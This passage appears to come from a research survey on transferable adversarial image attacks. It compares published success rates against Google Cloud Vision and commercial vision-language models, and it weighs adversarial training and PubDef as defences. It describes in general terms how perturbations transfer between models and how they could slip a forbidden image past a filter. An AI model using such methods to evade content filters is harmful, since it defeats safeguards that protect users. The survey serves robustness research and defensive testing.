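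Four papers from 2022 and 2023 compare a new attack with an older one on this service. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) starts from a combination of SIM, DIM, the blurred gradient and Nesterov momentum. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* uses a similar combination that includes Admix, and *StyLess* (2023) uses one that includes SIM. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) compares two trained generators. All rates are in percent.

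| Published | What counted as success | Pictures | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | A returned label close to the target | 100 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| October 2022 | The target, or a similar label, among ten returned | 500 | 46.4 | 68.4 |
| December 2022 | The same, averaged over five targets | 100 per target | 11.8 | 38.4 |
| April 2023 | A different top label | 1,000 | 75.6 | 85.2 |

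The new attacks' targeted success rates are all well above the 18% reported for the 2016 attack on Clarifai.com, but the services and the definitions of success differ. The definition can matter a lot. In the December 2022 test, the new attack succeeded 61% of the time when the target was a bulldog and "dog" and "companion dog" also counted, but 23% of the time when the target was a parachute and only "parachute" counted.

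Untargeted success rates are harder to interpret, because a service counts as fooled even when it moves from one reasonable label to another. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) consistently misled the service with plain noise, without using a surrogate model. A noise filter mostly restored the original answers. Any untargeted test on such a service therefore needs random noise of the same size as a control.

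In a test published by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, PGD changed the top label on 55% of pictures, DIM on 65%, brightness scaling on 66% and Admix on 67%. With 100 pictures per attack, the standard error of a difference between two of these rates is about 7 points if the samples are independent. The three augmentations' gains over PGD could therefore be chance, and the differences among them are too small to rank them. A trained generator reached 94%, a much clearer difference.

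### Vision-language models

In the 2026 tests on six commercial models that process both images and text, targeted attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after 300 steps. That is higher than any targeted rate in the table for Google Cloud Vision, but judging whether a written answer matches a target is a different test from checking a list of labels.

Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between vision-language models partly because many of these models learn to represent a picture and its caption by similar lists of numbers, so a change that moves a picture towards the wrong meaning in one model may do the same in another. The researchers also note that attacks often transfer poorly when they do not account for how a model combines pictures with text. Results from ImageNet classifiers could therefore overstate or understate how well attacks work on these systems.

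### What a defender can conclude

Worst-case adversarial training has been the most effective defense against augmentation attacks from ordinary surrogates, but it substantially reduces accuracy. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports 76.2% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50, 73.7% for one trained with a budget of half a brightness level, and 72.1% with a budget of one level. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports 54.5% for the most robust ResNet-50 in the same series, which had a budget of 8 levels. A network twice as wide reached 60.8%, so extra capacity recovers some of the loss.

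Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled the ordinary vision transformer ViT on 90.6% of images and the adversarially trained model on 60.9%, a difference of 29.7 points. On unattacked pictures, ViT's error was probably no higher than 7.5%, its rate under I-FGSM, while the adversarially trained model's was about 38.4%. If a share a of all pictures is attacked with OPS, adversarial training reduces the total number of mistakes only when

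$$29.7\,a > 30.9\,(1-a)$$

or when a is more than about 51%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly. A defender might accept many mislabelled holiday photographs to prevent one forbidden image from passing a filter, and a more accurate robust model would also lower the threshold.

Training on augmented attacks has limited promise as a defense. DIM, SIM and random brightness all produce adversarial images within the perturbation budget, so worst-case training already covers them if it uses the same budget and its inner maximization searches well enough. Augmentation helps attackers who lack the target's gradients, which the defender already has. Adversarial images generated on other networks might still add variety when the search is weak.

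The indirect evidence is discouraging. Ensemble adversarial training failed against later attacks, and NRP works mainly on perturbations like those it was trained on. PubDef, a newer defence, trains on adversarial images from a selection of 24 public models, including transformers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, its error was 4.6% on unattacked images and 85.5% under DIM at a budget of 16. The original tests of PubDef used a budget of 4, so this result shows only that its protection does not extend to much larger perturbations. Direct evidence would require training the same network with and without augmented attacks, using the same amount of computation, and testing both versions on attacks absent from their training.

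Augmented attacks are more clearly useful for testing. A defender should run them from both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, include a trained generator, and measure error on unattacked pictures and on pictures with random noise. White-box tests are still necessary because an attacker may find a better surrogate than the defender did.
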